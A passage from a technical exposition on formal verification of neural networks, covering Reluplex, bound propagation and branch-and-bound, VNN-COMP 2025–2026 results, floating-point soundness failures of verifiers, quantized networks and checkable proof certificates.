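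For example, the network y = r(x) − r(−x) returns its input. Suppose we ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. We write z₁ = x and z₂ = −x for the pre-activations, h₁ and h₂ for the neurons' outputs, and start with every variable at 0.

1. The output y = 0 is too small. Raising h₁ to 0.5 makes y = 0.5, and all the linear constraints now hold. But the first neuron is wrong, because h₁ = 0.5 while r(z₁) = 0.
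2. Raising z₁ to 0.5 repairs it. Since z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, this also sets x to 0.5 and z₂ to −0.5.
3. The second neuron is still correct, because r(−0.5) = 0 = h₂. The search ends with the solution x = 0.5.

Reluplex never had to choose a case for either neuron. When repairs are not enough, it splits a neuron into its two cases and backtracks if one leads to a contradiction. In the experiments, it could ignore or discard many of the units, which reduced the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

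The test networks were 45 early prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 rectified linear units, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the smallest output. Reluplex proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. These networks were about ten times as large as the largest that earlier methods could handle.

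According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original proof times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

### Why the worst case stays hard

The Reluplex paper also proves that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a network of rectified linear units is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every network.

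One half of the result is easy to show. If we know which units are on and off at a counterexample, the network becomes linear, and linear programming quickly finds such an input. The other half requires showing that verification is at least as hard as a problem already known to be NP-complete, such as 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses like "A or B or not C".

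We can turn such a list into a network. Let inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. The example clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and the neuron r(c − a − b) outputs 1 then and 0 otherwise. If we use one such neuron per clause and set y₁ to 1 minus the sum of their outputs, then y₁ = 1 exactly when every clause holds.

We also have to exclude input values between 0 and 1. The expression r(x) − r(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Let y₂ be the sum of these expressions over all inputs. Any inputs that give y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 are then a solution of the original list. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

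Typical networks can be easier to verify than the worst case, however. For the 2026 competition, Edoardo Manino supplied 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Half of these problems have a solution. Four verifiers gave the right answer on all 100 networks.

### Bound first, then split

The most successful verifiers today again enclose each activation function between linear bounds, but they add cases only where the bounds fail. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes verification as an optimisation problem. The claim y ≤ b holds if the minimum of b − y over the input box is at least 0, and any lower bound on this minimum that is at least 0 is enough to prove it.

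Branch-and-bound computes such a bound and, if the result is inconclusive, splits the problem in two and bounds each part separately. It also runs the concrete network on inputs that seem likely to violate the property, since a single real violation disproves it.

As an example, take the network y = r(x) − r(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1, and the claim y ≤ 0.6. We saw earlier that triangles around both neurons are too loose to prove it. Bound propagation works backwards from the output, y = h₁ − h₂:

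1. The pre-activations are z₁ = x, between −1 and 1, and z₂ = x − 0.5, between −1.5 and 0.5. Both neurons can be on or off.
2. Increasing h₁ increases y, so we need an upper line for h₁. The top edge of its triangle gives h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.
3. Increasing h₂ decreases y, so we need a lower line for h₂. The line h₂ ≥ α(x − 0.5) is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1.
4. Substituting both lines gives y ≤ (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α.

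The right-hand side is linear in x, so it is largest at an end of the interval. The bound on y is 1 with α = 0, 1.5 with α = 1, and 0.75 with α = 0.5. The last bound is the best possible, and it equals the spurious output that the solver found with triangles. The "α" in α-CROWN stands for these slopes, which the program adjusts by gradient steps.

Since 0.75 is above 0.6, we split the first neuron:

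| Case | Line for h₁ | Best α | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5x + 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x ≥ 0 | x | 1 | 0.5 |

Both cases are now below 0.6, so the claim holds.

In a deeper network, y could be the pre-activation of a neuron in the next layer. The same procedure gives a lower bound of −0.25 for y, so that neuron's range is [−0.25, 0.75] and its upper line is 0.75y + 0.1875. The program replaces the neuron with this line, then replaces y with its own bound in terms of x, and continues until only the inputs remain.

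When a neuron's pre-activation combines several inputs, splitting on its sign no longer divides the input box into smaller boxes. Suppose we are in the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and propagation has given y ≤ 1 + x₁ + x₂. Over the whole box, this only proves y ≤ 3. But for any β ≥ 0, −β(x₁ + x₂) cannot be negative in this case, so we can add it to the right-hand side. With β = 1, the inputs cancel and the bound drops to 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises multipliers like β along with the slopes.

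Each step is mainly multiplication by weights, which graphics processors do very quickly for many cases at once, whereas an SMT solver has to solve a linear problem for each case. Keeping only one upper and one lower line per neuron loses information that a full linear solver would use, but the speed makes up for this.

Tools also differ in what they split. PyRAT splits the input box for small networks and splits individual neurons for large networks of rectified linear units. NeuralSAT keeps the structure of an SMT solver, including clauses learned from contradictions, but finds those contradictions using an abstraction of the network.

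For smooth functions, a split cuts a neuron's pre-activation range at a point, and each part, or cell, gets its own pair of lines. The program creates these cells only where a proof has failed, and other neurons keep a single pair of lines.

### Merging neurons

Another way to handle a large network is to verify a smaller one in its place. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, by Elboher and colleagues, merges neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. Take the network

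y = 2r(x₁ − x₂) + 3r(0.8x₁ − 1.2x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1.

Both neurons have positive output weights, so larger pre-activations can only raise y. For each input, we keep the larger of the two incoming weights, 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, and add the output weights. This gives a network with a single hidden neuron,

y′ = 5r(x₁ − x₂).

Since the inputs are never negative, the merged neuron's pre-activation is at least as large as that of either original neuron, so y′ ≥ y everywhere. The largest y′ is 5, which proves y ≤ 5 for the original network. The original never exceeds 4.4, so y ≤ 4.5 is also true, but the merged network violates it at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. As with cells, this counterexample is spurious, and refinement separates the neurons again.

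This guarantee is narrower than the inclusion we used for cells. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the merged network outputs exactly 5, not the real output of 4.4. We can use the merged network to prove upper limits on y but not lower ones. For a lower limit, we would build a second network from the smaller incoming weights, 5r(0.8x₁ − 1.2x₂), whose output never exceeds y.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) recover inclusion by using intervals as weights. In the example, the merged neuron's weights could lie anywhere in [0.8, 1] and [−1.2, −1]. Its output at the same input ranges from 4 to 5, which includes 4.4.

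Merging reduces the number of neurons but doesn't change their activation functions, so a merged logistic network would still need linear bounds on its activations before a linear solver could verify it. These bounds don't reduce the number of neurons, but an engineer can use both methods on the same network.

### The verification competitions

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each task, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. As in SMT-based verification, the property file states the conditions a counterexample must meet, and a proof shows that no input meets them. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

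In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But 1,080 of these instances come from a single benchmark of tiny networks, all of which it solved. Without them its share is 91%. The results for individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
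| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. In 2017, verifying some of these properties took days.

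The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which presumably leaves most neurons fixed in one state. Transformers are also harder to enclose tightly because they multiply variables together and use softmax, a smooth function of several variables. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This is weak evidence, because the benchmark excludes most instances with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly declared everything safe would rarely be caught. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

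The share of instances solved also depends on how organisers choose them. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, the designers removed cases that simple bound propagation could already prove. Another benchmark uses image classifiers trained specifically to make robustness proofs easier. Its designer deliberately included 18 instances, out of 60, that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 in the competition, but it had timed out on only 5% of the 60,000 tasks from which the designer drew them.

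SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, helps to show how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then applies bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. The filtered benchmarks put SuperSimple at a disadvantage, but on ACAS Xu, which had no such filter, it still proved only 54 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 139. The tools also differ in other ways, so splitting may not explain the whole gap.

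In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported the same winner a year earlier, with 2,575 instances solved. The regular track then grew from 16 to 24 benchmarks, so the higher count in 2026 doesn't measure progress. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came a close second in 2026 with 3,108 instances. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

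NeVer2, the successor to Pulina and Tacchella's original tool, did not enter in either year, so its results are not directly comparable. Its best method took about ten seconds per claim in Demarchi and Guidotti's collision-avoidance test. The group's influence on the competition is clearer in VNN-LIB, the file format for properties. Ladner and colleagues cite a paper by Demarchi, Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella for this format. The first version of VNN-LIB was a subset of the standard language for SMT solvers.

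### Smooth activations and regression

Most of the competition networks use rectified linear units, but several benchmarks include the smooth functions that conservative abstraction was designed for:

| Task | Smooth functions | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sheared digits | logistic | 342,000 to 855,000 | 72 of 72 |
| Predicting power flows | logistic, sine, cosine, squares | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
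| Database and video-streaming predictions | logistic | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 of 194 |

The networks for sheared digits have the same design as those Wu and colleagues used to test guided refinement. Six tools now solve every instance in that benchmark. General-purpose solvers had earlier needed more than an hour to check some claims about networks with 64 logistic neurons.

These results don't show that a deep network made entirely of logistic neurons would be equally easy to verify. In the power-flow networks, the part that makes the prediction contains only rectified linear units. The smooth functions come afterwards, in a part that calculates how badly the prediction violates physical limits.

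The benchmarks also include three regression networks from Collins Aerospace, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor data. Their properties are similar to the ones in this account, and some require the estimate to stay in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. Seven tools solved all 62 instances. None of the benchmarks contains a support vector regressor, so the competition gives no direct evidence of how well verification scales for those models.

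The size of network that can be verified also depends on how much of the input space the claim covers. For image classifiers, a property usually covers small changes to one image. For the vision transformers, each pixel can change by at most 1/255 of its full range. The robot-arm claim covered the whole input box, and claims of that kind are most practical when there are few inputs. In one competition benchmark, the networks have two inputs and one output, and the tools must determine whether the output stays above or below a given number for all inputs between −2 and 2. Five tools solved all 32 instances, including those with the largest network, which has 67 million parameters. But most of that network's weights are zero, and the benchmark's designer generated the networks at random instead of training them for a task.

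Verifying a controller is harder, because safety may depend on every state the system can reach. The competition has 12 controller instances, with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools solved all of them.

### Compared with networks in use

Verifiers can now handle one large image classifier and some networks of the size used in engineering, such as the component-life estimators. The competition uses reduced versions of more complex systems. Its vision transformers have only two or three layers and are about 60% accurate on ordinary images. Its object detector is based on YOLOv2, which locates and labels objects in an image, but the detector's designers replaced the main part with a much smaller network and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels.

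Verifiers are even further from handling large language models. The sentence classifiers in the competition are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, the benchmark reduces the list to 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons labels it. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the right label for every list in a box. The box contains the lists for a set of rephrased sentences, but the proof does not cover the language model that produced them, so another rephrasing could fall outside the box.

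## Does the guarantee hold for the program that runs?

The soundness theorem is about a function over the real numbers, but a robot controller runs a compiled program that stores every number in 32 or 64 bits. A proof can fail to carry over to that program if someone rounds the constants in the abstract model the wrong way, if the deployed network rounds differently from the model, or if the solver that checked the model has a bug. Even if the proof does carry over, the proved property may not be the one that matters.

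### Rounding the bounds outward

A program has to round constants such as σ(1) = 0.731058… before it passes them to the solver. Suppose it keeps four decimals but rounds the wrong way, down where σ(1) is an upper bound and up where it is a lower bound:

- if 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 then 0.5 ≤ h ≤ 0.7310
- if 1 ≤ z ≤ 2 then 0.7311 ≤ h ≤ 0.8808

At z = 1 both constraints apply, and no h satisfies both, so the check excludes every input that produces z = 1. For example, the solver would report that σ(x) ≤ 0.73102 holds for every x between 0 and 1, although it is false at x = 1. If the precondition fixed x at exactly 1, the solver would confirm any claim, including false ones such as σ(1) ≤ 0.5.

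Rounding outward, as in the earlier examples, swaps the two constants, so at z = 1, h can be anything from 0.7310 to 0.7311, a range that includes the true value. The extra error is at most 0.0001 per neuron, so for one hidden layer the slack grows from pC/4 to at most (p/4 + 0.0001)C. With more decimals the difference is negligible. The program should compute each constant with a few spare digits before rounding, because the exponential function in a standard mathematical library may be wrong in the last digit.

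The weights need different treatment because they appear in equations, where neither rounding up nor rounding down is safe. A program that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers stores the weight 0.1 as about 0.1000000015. Every stored number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a solver that calculates with exact fractions can use it unchanged. If the engineer instead exports the weights with four decimals, the proof applies to a slightly different network.

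### Networks that verifiers wrongly passed

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits, 24 in the 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit format. The hardware rounds after every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues give the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). Computed from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic, this equals 0, because 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰. If we subtract first, the result is 2020. Software libraries choose the order that runs fastest, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

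Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these small differences into counterexamples. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier built on mixed-integer programming. Their attack has three steps:

1. Dim an image until MIPVerify only just declares it robust.
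2. Among the permitted changes to that image, find the one that leaves the correct label with the smallest lead.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, keep those that shrink the lead, and repeat until the label flips.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset and five implementations of the network's convolution layers, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that the program misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled out any such image. The fastest implementation, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. The results show that an attacker who controls the input can look for such failures systematically. They don't measure how often a proof fails by chance, because Jia and Rinard deliberately moved every image to the edge of what the verifier would accept.

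Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN, which encloses each neuron between two lines, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove robustness with so small a lead. To defeat this protection, Jia and Rinard designed a network whose last hidden neuron has a pre-activation that reaches 0 but never exceeds it in exact arithmetic. The rival label has a constant score of 0.0000001. CROWN's bounds implied that the neuron never switches on, but in all five implementations rounding errors could switch it on and flip the label. Cells can also sometimes prove a claim with no margin, so they offer no better protection.

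Zombori and colleagues attacked the verifier's arithmetic. At the inputs that matter, one neuron in their network adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The network adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1. MIPVerify passes the problem to a solver that may add the numbers in another order and get 0, which makes the neuron seem permanently off. The researchers tested 8,500 versions of the network with three solvers, and all three missed the neuron's effect every time.

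They then used this neuron as a hidden switch in a digit classifier. When the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a 0 to 1 scale, the classifier adds one to the digit it would otherwise report. That pixel is black in every test image, and the property allowed changes of up to 0.1, so an attacker could change the answer on every image. MIPVerify reported an error rate of 4.38%, the same as without the switch. A weight of 2⁵⁴ looks suspicious, but an attacker can spread it over 20 layers with weights of about 6.5 each, and MIPVerify missed this version nearly as often.

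Changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value defeats this particular attack. The network's accuracy stays the same, but ω and −ω no longer cancel. About half the time the switch is then permanently off, and otherwise the verifier can detect it. In a test where the switch still worked, the verifier detected it on 98.3% of the images. A solver that uses exact fractions would have detected the switch without this change, because the exact answer is 1. But it would be wrong about a network whose program adds ω and 1 first and gets 0.

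### Allowing for rounding errors

The most direct remedy is to add an error term E, a limit on how far the program's output can be from f(x) for any x in the input box. If the solver proves that a + E ≤ f(x) ≤ b − E over the box, the program's output stays between a and b.

We can calculate E from the weights. Each 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most about 6·10⁻⁸, barring overflow and underflow. In a robot-arm network with six inputs, each term of a hidden neuron's sum is rounded at most seven times, whatever the order of addition. If the absolute values of the terms add up to at most 20, the pre-activation is wrong by at most 7 · 6·10⁻⁸ · 20 ≈ 8.4·10⁻⁶. The logistic function reduces this error to at most a quarter, or 2.1·10⁻⁶. If computing the logistic function adds up to 10⁻⁶ and the absolute values of the output weights add up to 2, the output is wrong by up to about 6.2·10⁻⁶.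 Rounding in the output sum adds less than 10⁻⁶ if the bias is at most 1. The total is under a hundredth of a millimetre, so a proof for ±0.57499 metres would cover a program that has to stay within ±0.575.

For deeper networks, it is easier to include the rounding errors in the abstract model. We replace the equation for each pre-activation with two inequalities that let z differ from the weighted sum by up to its rounding error, and we widen the bounds on h in the same way. The constraints remain linear, and the inductive soundness proof now covers every run of the program.

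The error term has to be calculated rather than guessed. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a classifier for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because the rounding error may not be smaller than the difference. For the neuron with ω = 2⁵⁴ in 64-bit arithmetic, the calculation above gives an error term of about 12. The neuron's true output is at most 1, so a check with that error term would not have passed the network.

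Interval arithmetic with directed rounding finds such limits automatically. As Tsao and Talbot describe in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, the lower end of the interval is rounded down and the upper end up after every operation. Near 2⁵⁴, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are up to 4 apart, so ω + 1 lies in [ω, ω + 4], and subtracting ω gives [0, 4]. This interval contains the true answer, 1, and the 0 that a program would compute in this order. But if the verifier subtracts first, it gets [1, 1] and misses the 0. The interval is only certain to contain the program's result if the verifier and the program use the same order of operations. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that the documentation for such verifiers specify which implementations the results cover. Switching to a faster convolution algorithm or a chip with 16-bit numbers could invalidate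 the proof.

The compiler can also affect whether the guarantee holds. Urban and Miné (2021) report in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that, under the avionics standard DO-178C, verification of source code is valid for the compiled program only if the compilation is also certified. Aircraft developers can use CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like its source.

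### Verifying the quantized network

We can also change the network so that rounding becomes part of the model. Quantization replaces weights and neuron values with integers of a few bits, usually to save computing time. In the networks studied in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021), each neuron adds up integer products, divides the sum by a power of two, rounds, and limits the result to a fixed range. Integer sums don't depend on the order of addition unless they overflow, so an integer model can describe the program exactly. The solver works with bit-vectors, which are binary numbers of fixed length, instead of real numbers. A logistic function with 8-bit inputs would be a table of 256 values, so it would not need a conservative abstraction.

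The proof has to be about the quantized network, because quantization can break a property that held before. For example, f(x) = 0.3x satisfies f(1) ≥ 0.28, but if we store the weight in steps of 0.25, it becomes 0.25 and the property fails.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), a longer version of the paper, reports tests on a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. When each pixel could change by one unit, the method settled all 99 images checked, compared with 92 for an earlier encoding that used the same underlying solver. With changes of up to four units, it settled 54 of 97, compared with 1 for the earlier encoding. The method still uses conservative abstraction, first computing an interval for each neuron and then using it to simplify the constraints. Without these intervals, it settled 107 images across the whole test instead of 318.

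Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which probably makes it harder than the NP-complete problem for real-valued networks. Their proof depends on properties written in bit-vector logic and on numbers with exponentially many bits. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks already quantized to a given precision, with either linear or bit-vector properties, so quantization for 8-bit hardware does not put it in a harder class. They attribute the earlier result to the richer property language, but their theorem suggests that the very long numbers matter as well.

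### Proofs that another program can check

Everything so far assumes that the solver reasons correctly. A wrong "satisfiable" answer is easy to catch by running the network on the reported input. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no such input, so the solver has to supply a proof certificate as evidence instead.

For linear constraints, Farkas' lemma provides a short one. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply them by suitable nonnegative numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. Take the small network from the beginning, with y = 3s − 1 and the bound s ≤ 1, and suppose the solver has ruled out y > 2. The certificate is

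- 1 times y − 3s = −1
- 3 times s ≤ 1
- 1 times −y < −2

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −1 + 3 − 2 = 0, which gives 0 < 0. Anyone can check this without knowing how the solver found the multipliers.

When the solver has split cases, the certificate is a tree. Each branching point lists the cases, and each leaf has its own multipliers. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) presents such certificates for networks with piecewise linear activations. The checker confirms every step in the tree. If a leaf fails because of a rounding error in the verifier, the user gets a warning, and a second solver can supply a correct proof for that leaf. However, certificates can be very long. A method that always produced short ones would imply that NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false.

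The checker must also be trustworthy, but it is much smaller than a verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues for proving the checker correct rather than the verifier, because verifiers are too complex and too heavily optimised for speed. The first checker for Marabou, an SMT-based network verifier, was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so it was open to the same doubts as the verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including its use of Farkas' lemma. An earlier paper on the project, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), describes several checking modes that trade reliability against speed, because exact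 arithmetic is slower.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that most network verifiers still produce no certificates. Conservative abstraction has an advantage here because its constraints belong to a standard theory, for which several general-purpose SMT solvers can already produce proofs.

A certificate covers only the constraints that the solver received. With the badly rounded cells from the start of this section, the solver can add h ≤ 0.7310 and −h ≤ −0.7311 to get 0 ≤ −0.0001. A perfect checker would accept this derivation even though the safety claim would be false. The encoding therefore needs a separate proof that every bound encloses the function.

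### Testing the verifiers

Without certificates, researchers have to test verifiers for wrong answers, which is difficult because the right answers to hard instances are unknown. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built instances with known answers. They trained networks to misclassify one chosen point in the input box while classifying the points around it correctly, then discarded every chosen point that strong search methods could find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, and a verifier that reports any of these instances safe has a bug.

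| Networks | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs by α,β-CROWN | by NeuralSAT | by PyRAT | by Marabou (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With average pooling | 20 | 7 to 10 | 4 to 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformers | 20 | 0 | 0 | not supported | 19 |
| Logistic | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other rectified linear networks | 137 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

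The ranges depend on how the tool split cases. A count of zero is only weak evidence of soundness, because the tools left many instances undecided. The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a mistake in the library both tools use to compute bounds, not from rounding. The library assumed that the windows of an average-pooling layer never overlap. Until its developers fixed this, two apparently separate verifiers could have agreed on a false proof. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown.

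The 2025 verification competition included a version of this benchmark. According to the description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, every instance in that version has a counterexample. This weakens the test, because Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary instances so that developers could not assume that a counterexample always exists.

In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. Five of the 13 tools had none, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI coding tool. These counts are minimums, because the organisers can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they know the answer in advance.

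Rounding also complicates how competitions judge tools. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet its constraints exactly. If the output met its constraints only to within 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the result no longer counted against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also uses floating-point arithmetic, so borderline cases still depend on how it computes.

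In 2026, Tsao and Talbot looked for rounding failures by switching off the counterexample searches that verifiers normally run first. They used nine of the competition's networks that encode logic puzzles, with five minutes per instance. α,β-CROWN wrongly reported two networks as safe on a CPU and one on a GPU. The GPU version of PyRAT, which cannot control the direction of rounding, was wrong on two. With directed rounding on a CPU, PyRAT made no errors but finished only one instance. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, which also uses directed rounding, made no errors and solved two. Rounding is a plausible cause of the errors, since a solution to such a puzzle puts the output exactly on its limit, but the experiment doesn't rule out ordinary bugs. With their usual searches switched on, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition.

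### When the property is the wrong one

The usefulness of a correct proof depends on the property it proves. As in the robot arm example, an output can be within its proved limits and still be badly wrong. Similarly, an image classifier can be proved robust, meaning that small changes to an image don't affect its label, even if that label is incorrect.

Accuracy can fall as the proved property gets stronger. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that classify small colour photographs and were trained to make robustness proofs easier. One network, trained for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could also prove the answer robust for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

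Most trained models have no trusted reference, but an engineer who has one can verify accuracy directly. If the reference is a look-up table g with one input variable and straight-line interpolation, the solver can encode g exactly and check that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the range. Zakrzewski wanted something close to this for aircraft tables.

The guarantee also holds only for inputs that meet the precondition. A proof about a robot arm that assumes joint angles within given ranges doesn't apply if a faulty sensor reports an angle outside its range, or if the program passes degrees to a network trained on radians. Before using the prediction, a program can check each input against its limits, which takes two comparisons per input, and switch to a safe default if any input is out of range. This check catches a faulty sensor only when its reading is out of range. If the reading is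 wrong but in range, the network's output will be within its proved limits but may still send the arm to the wrong place.
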